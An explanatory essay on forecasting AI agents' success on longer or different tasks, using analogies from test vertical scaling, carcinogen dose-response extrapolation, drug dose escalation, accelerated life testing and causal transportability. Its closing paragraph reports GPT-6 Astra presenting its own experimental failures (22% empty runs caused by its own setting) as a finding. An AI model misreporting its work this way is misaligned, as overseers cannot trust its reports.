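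The evaluators may also have results from a stronger model that has already attempted the long tasks. These are useful if a task has the same difficulty for every model, as the simplest version of item response theory assumes. The chance of success then depends only on d − a, the task's difficulty minus the model's ability. The evaluators can estimate a long task's difficulty from the stronger model's results and the weaker model's ability from its results on easier tasks, then predict how likely the weaker model is to succeed on the long task without having tested it there.

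Suppose the team's model solves 50% of the two-hour tasks and a stronger model solves 88% of them. If we treat the tasks within each group as equally hard, the stronger model's ability is two units higher on the logistic scale. If the stronger model solves 50% of the sixteen-hour tasks, those tasks are two units harder than the two-hour ones, and the team's model should solve about 12% of them. This prediction requires no assumption about how difficulty grows with human time.

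The prediction still depends on the shape of the curve. If the chance of success follows Curve B's shape, exp(−e^(d − a)), the same three success rates give a prediction of about 2%. If other weak models have attempted the sixteen-hour tasks, the team can choose between the shapes by hiding those results, predicting them with each shape and seeing which predicts better.

There is some evidence that different models share a difficulty scale on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual analysis, which gives each AI its own slope, with one that gives all 26 AIs the same slope. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. That supports a common scale within the range of tasks METR has used, but they also had to allow extra variation for particular pairings of AI and task, so one difficulty value per task does not fully capture how hard the task is for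 each AI. The assumption of a common scale could fail badly on long tasks if the stronger model succeeds because of something the weaker one lacks entirely, such as a way to store notes. It is also less plausible if the long tasks differ in kind from the short ones.

Schools have long relied on the same assumption. Third and fourth graders take different math tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Briggs's *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* describes the usual solution, which goes back to a method from 1925. Pupils in neighboring grades answer some of the same questions, and their results on these questions show how far apart the two groups are. The Florida Department of Education, for example, gave the same linking questions to seventh and eighth graders. Repeating this for each pair of neighboring grades produces a single scale, called a vertical scale. Interest in tracking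 pupils' growth this way was especially strong after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, according to the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Module 31 Scaling I Overview of Procedures* (2025).

*Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* reports that the measured distance between two grades depends on which common questions link them. In math results from grades 3 to 7, pupils seemed to improve much more from one grade to the next when the linking questions came from the upper grade than when they came from the lower one, and a mixture gave results in between. If every question had the same difficulty for both grades, any set of common questions would give the same distance, apart from sampling error.

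A likely explanation is that the older pupils had studied the upper-grade material and the younger ones hadn't. AI models could produce the same pattern. If the linking tasks resemble the stronger model's training more than the weaker model's, the difference in ability will look larger than it is, and the prediction for the weaker model on other hard tasks will be too low.

The statistical method used to build a scale also affects how much growth it shows. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* describes eight scales built from the same Colorado reading tests, using different formulas, linking methods and ways of estimating ability. All eight showed growth slowing in higher grades, but the amount of growth depended on how far each scale stretched or compressed the differences between pupils. An AI evaluator could make the equivalent error by ranking tasks correctly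 but misjudging how much harder the long ones are.

Linking can work well when its assumptions hold. *Effects of vertical scaling methods on linear growth estimation* found no gross bias in growth estimates, even with fairly small samples, as long as the formula was appropriate and the test had at least 20 questions. Teams linking AI models should therefore worry less about the number of runs than about whether different sets of common tasks give the same answer.

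| Assumption | What it buys | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise changes a task's difficulty before the curve applies, in the same way at every length | Predictions of graded scores on longer tasks, as far out as the hardest tested tasks reach | See whether low scores on shorter tasks match median scores on longer tasks within the tested range |
| After conversion to ranks, the relation is nearly straight at the edge of the data | Predictions of a median outcome that has no upper limit, such as cost | Start the fit at different points, then hide the most extreme results and predict them |
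| The highest risk scores follow a straight-line tail, and the test includes every important kind of query | A forecast of the worst result among many more queries from the same source | Compare the forecast with a much larger sample, and search separately for rare kinds of query |
| Each task has the same difficulty for every model | Predictions for a weaker model on tasks that only stronger models have attempted | Hide some weak models' results on hard tasks and predict them, then repeat the linking with different common tasks |

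## What has dose-response modeling learned about predicting outside the tested doses?

Toxicologists have been extending dose-response curves past their data for more than sixty years. They want to know whether the small amounts of a chemical that people get from food, air or water cause cancer. At those doses the cancers may be too rare for any affordable experiment to detect, so laboratories give rats and mice much larger doses and use the results to estimate the risk at low ones. A conventional study has about 50 animals per dose group. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), that is generally enough to model increases in tumor incidence of 1% to 10%. But the EPA often aims to keep the lifetime risk to one extra cancer per million people. An experimenter would need about three million animals to have a 95% chance of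 seeing even one tumor at that rate.

The dose-response curve gives the probability or severity of harm as a function of dose. It resembles the success curve, with dose in place of difficulty and tumors in place of failed tasks. Most of the debate is about its shape at low doses. A threshold is a dose below which the chemical has no effect. The linear no-threshold model assumes there is no such dose and that the added risk is proportional to dose down to zero, so if some dose causes one extra cancer per thousand people, a thousandth of that dose would cause one per million.

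In 1958 the US Congress avoided having to predict risks below the tested doses by banning food additives that cause cancer in animals at any dose. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012) describes the alternative that Mantel and Bryan proposed. They would pick a tiny risk, such as one in 100 million, and extend a curve down from the tested doses to find the dose that carries it. They called this the "virtually safe dose", and it depends heavily on which curve is used.

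### Similar near the data, thousands of times apart below it

Ochratoxin A is a mold toxin that occurs in grain and coffee. In a two-year study, male rats received 0, 21, 70 or 210 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Kidney tumors appeared in 1 of 50, 1 of 51, 20 of 51 and 36 of 50 animals. *Maternal-Fetal Cancer Risk Assessment of Ochratoxin A during Pregnancy* reports eight curves fitted to these counts and, for each, the dose at which the extra risk is 10%. Extra risk is the chance that the dose causes a tumor in an animal that would not otherwise have had one:

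extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

where P(d) is the tumor probability at dose d. The eight estimates run from 18.6 to 52.4 micrograms, less than a threefold range. The next table takes three of the curves and extends them to an extra risk of one in a million.

| Curve | Dose for 10% extra risk (micrograms per kg per day) | Dose for one-in-a-million extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 18.6 | 0.00018 |
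| Weibull | 28.7 | 0.004 |
| Log-probit | 33.2 | 1.3 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 1.8 near the data and by a factor of about 7,000 at a risk of one in a million. The one-hit curve assumes that a single molecular event can start a cancer. This makes risk proportional to dose at small doses, so dividing the dose by 1,000 also divides the risk by 1,000. The same division cuts the risk by a factor of about 8,000 on the Weibull curve, because its exponent here is about 1.3. The log-probit curve assumes that each animal has its own tolerance and that the logarithms of these tolerances follow a bell curve. As the dose shrinks, its risk eventually falls faster than any power of the dose. It fits the rat counts best of the three, but that advantage comes from animals given at least 21 micrograms a day.

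A much larger experiment had the same problem. Bailey and colleagues fed a carcinogen from soot and smoke, dibenzo[a,l]pyrene, to 40,800 rainbow trout, which are far cheaper to keep than rodents and rarely get liver cancer otherwise. They fitted nine curves to the tumor counts, three of which matched the data well. According to Idahosa-Taylor, two of those three put the dose that carries a one-in-a-million extra risk of liver cancer at 66 and 186 parts per billion in the feed. EPA's default, a straight line drawn down from the 10% level, put it at 0.126 parts per billion, roughly 500 to 1,500 times lower.

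The two fitted curves differ by a factor of less than three, so most of that gap is between a rule and the curves. The trout data do count against the straight line for this chemical in this fish, because the best-fitting curve had a slope of about 2.3 on logarithmic scales, where proportionality would give 1. But nobody could check whether the curve kept that slope down to one in a million.

### The megamouse study

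The most famous attempt to measure the lower end directly was the ED01 study, named after the effective dose for a 1% response. The US National Center for Toxicological Research fed 2-acetylaminofluorene, a well-known carcinogen, to 24,192 female mice at eight dietary levels from 0 to 150 parts per million. The study had 81 treatment groups. It was large enough to estimate the dose that causes a 1% increase above the background rate, whereas ordinary studies could detect only increases of about 4% to 6%.

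The chemical caused tumors in the liver and the bladder. Liver tumors increased fairly steadily with dose, while bladder tumors were rare at the lower doses and then rose steeply. EPA notes that the two dose-response curves cross somewhere between a 10% and a 1% response, so ranking the organs by their tumor rates at high doses would give the wrong order at low doses. The slope of each curve at a 10% response hinted at the crossing, which is why the agency wants assessors to report the slope along with the dose.

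The study did not settle whether a threshold exists. Its investigators saw a nearly linear response and dismissed a threshold. A Society of Toxicology committee reanalyzed the data, accounting for how long tumors took to appear, and concluded that the chemical had no effect on bladder tumors below 60 parts per million. When the committee left time out, the curve looked linear again.

Whether the data seemed to show a threshold also depended on how they were plotted. Idahosa-Taylor recounts that Purchase and Auton plotted the same results in two ways, both with dose on a logarithmic scale. The bladder data seemed to show a threshold when tumor incidence was on a linear scale, but much less of one when incidence was logarithmic too. Waddell later plotted dose as the number of molecules, on a logarithmic scale, and reported thresholds for both organs. Critics objected that this left out the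 control group, since zero has no logarithm, and that the right measure of dose depends on how the chemical acts in the body.

Purchase and Auton also calculated that confirming the small change in bladder tumors seen at the lowest dose would have taken 27,000 mice in that group alone, more than in the whole experiment, even if the background rate were known exactly. *A general dose-response relationship for chronic chemical and other health stressors* still counts ED01 among the few datasets rich enough for a general comparison of models. EPA's guidelines for effects other than cancer no longer assume thresholds, because it is hard to distinguish a true threshold from a very flat curve experimentally.

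Peto and colleagues found the same kind of difference between organs in a British study of almost 5,000 rats, which were given one of two nitrosamines in their drinking water. Below 1 part per million, liver tumors were roughly proportional to dose, but esophageal tumors were not. About 25% of rats developed liver tumors at 1 part per million, and about 2.5% did at 0.1. Peto and colleagues thought the liver pattern probably continued at even lower doses, but they could not test this. The lowest doses they used produced only about 20 liver tumors, so they had to pool both sexes and both chemicals to see any pattern there.

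Infection researchers can sometimes run the check that cancer researchers can't. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* describes experiments on 2,073 insect larvae exposed to a bacterium. To imitate normal practice, the researchers fitted standard curves only to doses that infected more than 20% of the larvae, then compared the predictions with the low-dose results they had left out. Even the curve that fit the high doses better overestimated the risk at low doses. The curves assume that each bacterium acts independently, but these bacteria help one another by releasing toxins, so a small number of them is less dangerous than the curves predict.

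### Anchor the estimate in the data, then apply a rule

Regulators therefore use the fitted curve only to estimate a dose near the bottom of the tested range. They apply a fixed rule below this dose, which EPA calls the point of departure. The method works mainly because commonly used models give similar estimates of the dose at response levels as low as 1%.

The benchmark dose is a common way to choose this point. An assessor picks a small response, often 10% extra risk for tumors, and estimates the dose that produces it. The assessor usually uses the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval, so a small or noisy study leads to a stricter limit.

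The next step depends on what is known about how the chemical causes tumors, which EPA calls the mode of action. If the chemical directly damages DNA, or its mode of action is unknown, assessors following EPA's guidelines draw a straight line from the point of departure to zero. If there is good evidence for a mode of action whose effect falls faster than that line, they can divide the point of departure by safety factors to set a reference dose. For effects other than cancer, *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures* gives 100 as a common factor, traditionally 10 for differences between animals and people multiplied by 10 for differences among people.

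The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) avoids estimating the risk at low doses for carcinogens that damage DNA. Instead, it calculates a margin of exposure by dividing the lower bound on the benchmark dose by the amount people consume. It now also recommends averaging several curves to estimate the benchmark dose. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* explains that a margin above 10,000 counts as a low priority for action. That cutoff gives the same limit as EPA's straight line would for a risk of one in 100,000, because a line from a 10% risk reaches that level at a ten-thousandth of the dose.

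With this method, the result depends much less on the fitted curve and more on the extrapolation rule. For example, two assessments of the flame retardant tetrabromobisphenol A used the same tumor data from rats but chose different curves, which moved the point of departure by about 20%. One then extrapolated linearly, while the other assumed a threshold. *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A* reports the resulting limits as 0.22 and 20 milligrams a day, about 90-fold apart.

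A rule with that much influence leads to disputes that data can't resolve. In late 2025, EPA proposed replacing the linear model with a threshold in its formaldehyde assessment. The change would nearly double the amount the agency considers safe to inhale. ProPublica reported that EPA scientists had earlier examined and rejected the threshold approach, that the National Academies had supported that decision, and that two officials involved in the change had worked for the chemical industry's main trade group. The agency said it was correcting flawed analyses.

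*Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), a memo from EPA's deputy administrator, calls the choice of curve a "science policy" judgment and leaves it to the offices that write each set of rules. One of Fotouhi's complaints is that cautious assumptions accumulate. The memo cites critics who said EPA's earlier value for ethylene oxide was at least 10,000 times below the levels that occur naturally in the human body. But it attributes only a factor of up to five to the choice of curve and the use of an upper confidence limit.

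The linear rule can also underestimate risk. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, painted a carcinogen on mice and then treated some of them with a substance that promotes tumors. In those mice, a 30-fold cut in the carcinogen dose reduced tumors only threefold. A straight line from the result at the highest dose to zero would have predicted a 30-fold reduction, understating the risk at the lower dose by a factor of ten.

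### When the mechanism is known

Knowledge of the mechanism can justify abandoning the default when a better curve through the data could not, as happened with saccharin. Saccharin causes bladder tumors in rats, and for years the US National Toxicology Program listed it as reasonably expected to cause cancer in humans. According to OEHHA, California's agency for chemical health hazards, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that the tumors depend on features of rat urine that humans don't share, and the National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list the next year.

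Turning a mechanism into numerical predictions is much harder. Some toxicologists have built models of how a chemical moves through the body, damages cells and causes tumors. *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?* found that after 20 years, only a few of these models had been used to estimate low-dose risk, and none had gained wide acceptance. Most lacked measurements for at least one intermediate step. The modelers filled the gap with an ordinary curve fitted to tumor counts, and the low-dose estimate then depended on that curve. A model of how an AI agent's failures accumulate over a task could have the same weakness if nobody has measured the individual steps.

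The linear model can also be defended without assuming that a single molecule can cause cancer. People differ in their thresholds, and some are already close to theirs because of other exposures or disease, so the population curve can rise smoothly from zero even if every individual has a sharp threshold. The *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* says that, partly for this reason, most participants favored linear extrapolation for populations when no adequate model of the mechanism exists. The success curve is also an average, over tasks, so it can decline gently even if the model's chance of success on a particular task drops sharply.

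### Raising the dose in small steps

The manager wants a prediction for harder tasks, so a closer comparison is with drug trials, where doctors start at a low dose and go up. To set the first human dose, researchers find a dose that causes no serious harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by a safety factor, often ten or more. They give that dose to a few people, wait, and raise it only if the results are acceptable.

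In the traditional trial design for cancer drugs, three patients get the same dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose, and escalation stops once two patients at that dose have had serious side effects. This rule doesn't require a dose-response curve, but it uses only the results at the current dose and often gives many patients doses too low to help them.

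John O'Quigley and colleagues proposed the continual reassessment method in 1990 to use all the results. The doctors choose a tolerable rate of serious side effects, say 20%, and write down a guess for each dose level. A simple version then assumes

p = q^θ

where q is the initial guess for a dose, p the updated estimate, and θ a single number that starts near 1. Suppose the guesses for five levels are 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%. If early patients do worse than expected and θ falls to 0.7, the estimates become 12%, 20%, 32%, 48% and 62%. The next patient gets the second level, where the estimate is now closest to the target. After each patient or small group, the doctors update θ and choose again. Modern versions usually start at the lowest level, never skip an untested one, and stop if even the lowest looks too harmful.

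The formula can be badly wrong about doses far above the current one without doing much harm, because nobody acts on those estimates until patients have taken the doses in between. The team in the running example could similarly build four-hour tasks before predicting success on sixteen-hour ones. Curve A predicts 36.5% success at four hours. If the team ran 40 different four-hour tasks and stopped relying on the curve after eight or fewer successes, it would abandon a correct curve only about 2% of the time. If the true success rate were 10%, it would almost always abandon the curve.

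Raising the dose in small steps protects people only if the first dose is safe and harm appears before the next person is exposed. Neither condition held in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate immune cells called T cells. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received it at a dose 500 times lower than one that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes they began to have a massive release of inflammatory signals, and all six developed multiple organ failure. They all survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

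The trial's plan included a series of higher doses, but the disaster happened at the first dose. The men received their infusions about ten minutes apart, which was too soon for the staff to see how the first man reacted before dosing the next. Later research suggested that the monkeys were a poor guide because certain T cells in those monkeys have lost the receptor that TGN1412 activates, while the corresponding human cells carry it. The 500-fold margin allowed for large differences in sensitivity, but not for a response that the monkeys were largely unable to have.

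An expert group set up by the British government recommended that researchers initially give new drugs of this type to one person at a time. It also wanted them to consider the lowest dose expected to have a biological effect in humans, instead of relying only on the highest dose that animals had tolerated. Later estimates suggest that, at the dose the six men received, TGN1412 would have occupied around 90% of its target receptors.

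### Making parts fail sooner

Engineers often need to know whether a component will last ten years but have only a few months to test it. In accelerated life testing, they run it at a higher temperature, voltage or load, measure how soon it fails, and extrapolate to normal use. For failures caused by a chemical reaction, a standard formula gives the speedup from temperature:

speedup = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

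Here the temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly temperature affects the reaction's speed. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value for some failures in electronics, a test at 125°C runs about 78 times as fast as use at 55°C, so a thousand hours of testing represent almost nine years of use. If E is actually 0.5 electronvolts, the test runs only 22 times as fast and represents about two and a half years.

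The formula works only if the same mechanism causes failures at both temperatures. Suppose a second mechanism, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, causes one in 20 failures in the oven. Heat speeds it up far less than the main mechanism, so at 55°C it causes almost two in five failures, and parts fail about 55% more often than predicted. The test can also predict too many failures, as when a plastic softens in the oven and causes failures that would never happen in use.

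Engineers therefore test at several temperatures and cut open failed parts to see what broke. If heat just speeds up a single process, the relative spread of lifetimes should be the same at every temperature. A change in that spread suggests that another mechanism has taken over. But they can inspect only the failures they have produced, and a mechanism too slow to appear in the oven may still be the main cause of failure after nine years.

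### How much of this applies to task difficulty

Evaluators can most safely borrow the practice of separating an estimate near the data from a rule for extrapolating beyond it. A team could estimate the longest tasks on which its model succeeds at least 80% of the time, report the lower end of the interval for that length, and state separately what it assumes about longer tasks. Readers who reject the assumption could then still use the estimate. Escalation, which here means raising task difficulty in steps, also transfers well, and in some ways it is easier for evaluators than for doctors. Evaluators can run the same model repeatedly, and in a secure test environment a failed attempt hurts nobody. Their main expense is building the harder tasks.

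The linear rule transfers badly to task difficulty because it needs data on both sides of the range being predicted. Low-dose extrapolation has this, since the control group shows what happens at zero dose. If risk never falls as dose increases, the true risk at a low dose must lie between the control group's rate and the rate at the lowest tested dose. The hard end of the difficulty scale has no equivalent of the control group. Everyone expects success to reach zero somewhere, but nobody knows whether that happens with five-hour tasks or five-year tasks, so there is no second point to draw the line to.

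Dose is also a physical quantity. Half a milligram contains half as many molecules as a milligram, which makes it possible to reason from single molecular hits, although toxicologists still disagree about which measure of dose to use. The hours an engineer would need for a task do not act on the model, and nothing similar explains why doubling them should have a particular effect.

An experimenter also assigns the dose. In ED01 the investigators could put similar mice on different diets, so a difference in tumors between large groups was an effect of the chemical. To compare two-hour programming tasks with sixteen-hour ones, an evaluator uses different tasks, and the longer ones probably also involve more files, vaguer instructions and different skills. If success is lower on the longer tasks, length may be only part of the reason. Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi are an exception, because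 the evaluator can add a disk without changing the rules, but few jobs that people want done are like that.

Finally, toxicologists usually know which mistake they would rather make. Setting a limit too loosely may kill people, while setting it too strictly may cost money, so a rule that tends to overstate risk is a defensible default. With AI models, the cautious direction depends on the question. A manager deciding whether to give a model two-day jobs should worry about overestimating its success rate, but an evaluator asking whether the same model could carry out a two-day cyberattack should worry about underestimating it. If they know only that the rate is between 0 and 50%, as in the running example, the manager should plan for 0% and the evaluator for 50%.

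## What if the harder tasks also differ in kind?

The manager's two-day jobs differ from the team's self-contained, automatically checked tests in more than length. A two-day job may start with a vague customer request and depend on decisions the company made years ago, and nobody may know whether it went well until the following month. Predicting success on such jobs therefore requires extrapolating to a different kind of task as well as a longer one. Even a perfect success curve for the test tasks would account only for the difference in length.

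Medical researchers face the same problem when they apply a trial from one place to patients in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature had mostly listed "threats", or reasons a result might not carry over, and rarely stated the assumptions under which it would. Researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent and stating an assumption invites criticism. METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons is a frank list of threats, including that real work often has less well-defined goals than METR's test tasks and is "messier". Pearl and Bareinboim's method turns a list like this into explicit assumptions, and sometimes into a corrected estimate.

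### Carrying a result from one city to another

Their standard example, which Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, also use, is a randomized trial in Los Angeles. Researchers want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age affects how people respond, the average result from Los Angeles is wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group and weight it by New York's ages:

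P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here P is a probability in the study population (Los Angeles) and P\* a probability in the target population (New York). The outcome is y, the treatment is x, and z is an age group. The notation do(x) means that the experimenter assigned the treatment rather than observing who happened to get it. Σ_z means summing over all age groups. The first factor on the right comes from the trial and the second from New York's census, so nobody has to repeat the trial in New York.

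Bareinboim and Pearl call this a transport formula. Transportability is the question of whether a relation measured in one population holds in another, perhaps after such an adjustment. To answer it, they draw a selection diagram, in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to effects. Here, treatment and age both have arrows to the outcome. The analyst then adds a square node, S, with an arrow to every variable that might be determined differently in the two populations. In this example, S points only to age. By leaving out an arrow from S to the outcome, the analyst assumes that treatment and age affect the outcome in the same way in both cities.

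Adjusting for z is enough if x and z together block every path from S to the outcome. In other words, once the researchers know a person's treatment and age group, knowing the city doesn't help them predict the outcome.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can make a correct result wrong. In Bareinboim and Pearl's second example, the researchers have measured language skills instead of age. The two cities have the same age distribution but differ in language skills, which don't affect the outcome. The Los Angeles average therefore holds in New York without adjustment. Reweighting it by language skills would make it wrong, because people with equal skills in the two cities tend to differ in age. The data could look the same as in the first example, so choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes what.

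An evaluation team can get a forecast wrong by reweighting its results with a label that testers and users apply differently. Suppose testers tag 20% of their tasks "complex", while the company's engineers use the tag more freely and put it on 80% of their jobs. If the work is otherwise the same, the model will do equally well on both, but a team that reweights by the tag will lower its forecast for no reason.

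### The same model on a different mix of tasks

For an AI evaluation, x is the model with its tools, y is success, and z is the kind of task. Performing do(x) is easy because the evaluator decides which model attempts which task. It is difficult to find a z that captures every relevant difference between the tests and the real jobs.

Suppose the team sorts its one-hour tasks into clean ones, which have a clear goal and quick feedback, and messy ones, which lack at least one of these.

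| Kind of one-hour task | Model's success rate | Share of tested tasks | Share of target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| Messy | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The transport formula gives

tested tasks: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

target tasks: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

The running example's success curve also gives 64% for one-hour tasks. Success drops by 18 points to 46%, even though the model is the same and the tasks aren't any longer. On that curve, success doesn't fall to 46% until tasks take almost two and a half hours.

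The corrected figure is also less precise. If the team tested 40 clean tasks and 10 messy ones, the typical sampling error is about 7 points for the 64% figure and about 12 points for the 46% figure. The error is larger because the ten messy tasks carry four fifths of the weight in the corrected figure.

A changing mix of clean and messy tasks can also change the shape of the success curve. Suppose a model solves 70% of clean tasks and 40% of messy ones, regardless of length. If 80% of the five-minute tasks in the suite are clean but only 20% of the two-hour ones are, success will fall from 64% to 46%. An analyst who attributes the drop to length and extends the trend will predict too little success on longer tasks. Predicting too much success is probably the more common error, since clean tasks are easier to build and grade. If a suite stays 80% clean at every length while real jobs get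 messier as they get longer, the curve will overestimate success on those jobs.

Some differences between tests and real jobs arise only once the agent is working. Bareinboim and Pearl's third example is a biological marker that the treatment itself affects, such as blood pressure. The weights must then be P\*(z | x), the frequency of each level of the marker among people in the target population who get the treatment. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be whether it gets the company's software running. Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks when it gets the software running and 10% when it doesn't. If it gets the software running in 90% of the tests, its overall success rate there is 64%. If it does so on only half of the company's jobs, the predicted success rate is 40%. The team could measure that share by letting the agent work on real jobs for half an hour each, without waiting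 to grade any finished two-day job.

Reweighting can't correct for a difference that directly affects the outcome. For example, a test may accept any code that passes a set of checks, while the company's engineers also reject code they would find hard to maintain. In the selection diagram, this difference is an arrow from S directly to success. The team needs some results graded by the company's standard, because the test results alone can't show how many passing solutions the engineers would reject.

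### When no tested task is like the target

The transport formula needs a success rate for every kind of task in the target. This requirement is called overlap, or positivity in statistics: P(z) must be above zero wherever P\*(z) is. Suppose the manager looks more closely and finds that 40% of the jobs require the agent to get missing information from colleagues, which no tested task did. Another 20% are clean and 40% are messy but self-contained. Then

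success on target tasks = 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.4 × q = 30% + 0.4 × q

where q is the model's success rate on jobs that involve colleagues. The team has no data on q, and running the existing tests again won't provide any.

METR wrote in its January note that none of the tasks in its time-horizon suite involved a back-and-forth with a human, whereas most of the months-long work people do requires collaboration. It also wrote that the tests provide no right answer to whether a model with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job independently, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give an employee.

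The simplest remedy is for the team to predict success only for the 60% of jobs that are self-contained, where the rate is 30/60, or 50%. This is useful if the manager can tell in advance which jobs are self-contained, though it leaves the other 40% without a prediction.

If the manager needs a figure for all the jobs, the team can give bounds. Since q lies between 0 and 100%, overall success lies between 30% and 70%. The range is 40 points wide because the tests left out 40% of the jobs. If the team assumes that jobs involving colleagues are no easier than messy self-contained ones, q is at most 40% and the upper bound falls to 46%.

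The team can also fill the gap with a model built from outside information, as Zivich and colleagues have proposed for medical studies that lack part of the target population. For example, the team might have records of how similar agents did when they had to consult people. If these records suggest that q is between 15% and 30%, the overall prediction is 36% to 42%. That range is much narrower than the bounds, but only because of the outside information. The team should publish the values of q it assumed so that readers who doubt them can substitute others.

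Leaving the awkward feature out of the formula also produces a prediction, but it relies on the strong, unstated assumption that the feature makes no difference.

Predicting success on longer tasks is also a case of missing overlap, but tasks can be ordered by length, so the results at one and two hours give some indication of what to expect at four. A job that involves colleagues, however, doesn't lie further along any scale the team has measured.

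Overlap can also fail for combinations of features. A suite may include long tasks and messy tasks but no task that is both. Five yes-or-no features and four length bands give 128 combinations, so METR's 228 tasks would average fewer than two per combination. The problem is worst when users need very high reliability. In its note, METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band, partly because a less varied suite might omit the type of task the model fails.

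### How much the domain matters

These corrections are needed because a model doesn't do equally well on all tasks of the same length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models at the time had 50% time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. In visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

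A gap that large could affect the prediction more than any error in the shape of the success curve. If the team's model had the same slope but a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a graphical interface, its success rate on two-hour tasks of that kind would be between 2% and 5% instead of 50%.

The poor results on computer-use tasks may have a narrow cause. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined in the paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. An engineer reading a description of a two-hour office task would probably not expect clicking to be the difficult part. However, inaccurate clicks may not explain the similarly poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure.

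The size of the gap is uncertain. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR had to assume a slope taken from its software tasks, and it warns that the resulting horizons can have large errors. The models also date from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models use computers, but they are still good evidence that a single model's horizon can differ greatly between domains. METR's January note gives a more extreme example, in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

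In some domains, length hardly predicts success at all. On a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend suggests that its success rate would stay above 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR doesn't treat this as a horizon of 1,000 minutes. It excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. (In the running example the factor is 1.74.)

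Long videos may be easy because most of the footage is irrelevant. To check, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the video's length. People can skip through a video, so its length is also a poor measure of how long they would take to answer.

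Pay also failed to predict difficulty for OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices. Expensive jobs should take more hours, yet o1 did not do significantly worse on them. The July article calls this surprising, because the jobs seem close to other realistic software tests on which human time does predict success. METR's January note still had no explanation. Price may be a poor guide to hours, or the long jobs may have been hard for people in ways that didn't affect the model. Either way, a low price is not good evidence that a model will do a job reliably.

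A difference in slope is a bigger problem for the transport formula than a difference in level. A few tests in a new domain can correct the prediction if the domain only lowers success by a fixed amount, but if length has a different effect there, the team needs tests at several lengths before it can use its curve.

The ranking of models can also change with the domain. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The differences are small, but the ranking of two models can't reverse if one ability and one shared difficulty scale explain all their results.

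### Work that no program can grade

Nearly all the tasks described so far have an answer that a program can check. According to METR's January note, this matters because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, and they can train on any task that a program can grade. A test made of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones developers train on, which is difficult to achieve. The selection of tasks is also biased, because benchmark designers mostly choose ones that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two.

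Almost every tested task can be graded by a program, which isn't true of many real jobs. Evaluators can partly close this gap by including tasks that people have to grade, though human grading takes longer and requires judgment about what counts as good.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own normal work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But they say an employee who handed in any of the work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision.

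The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that the experiment ran and produced a report could easily have missed this mistake.

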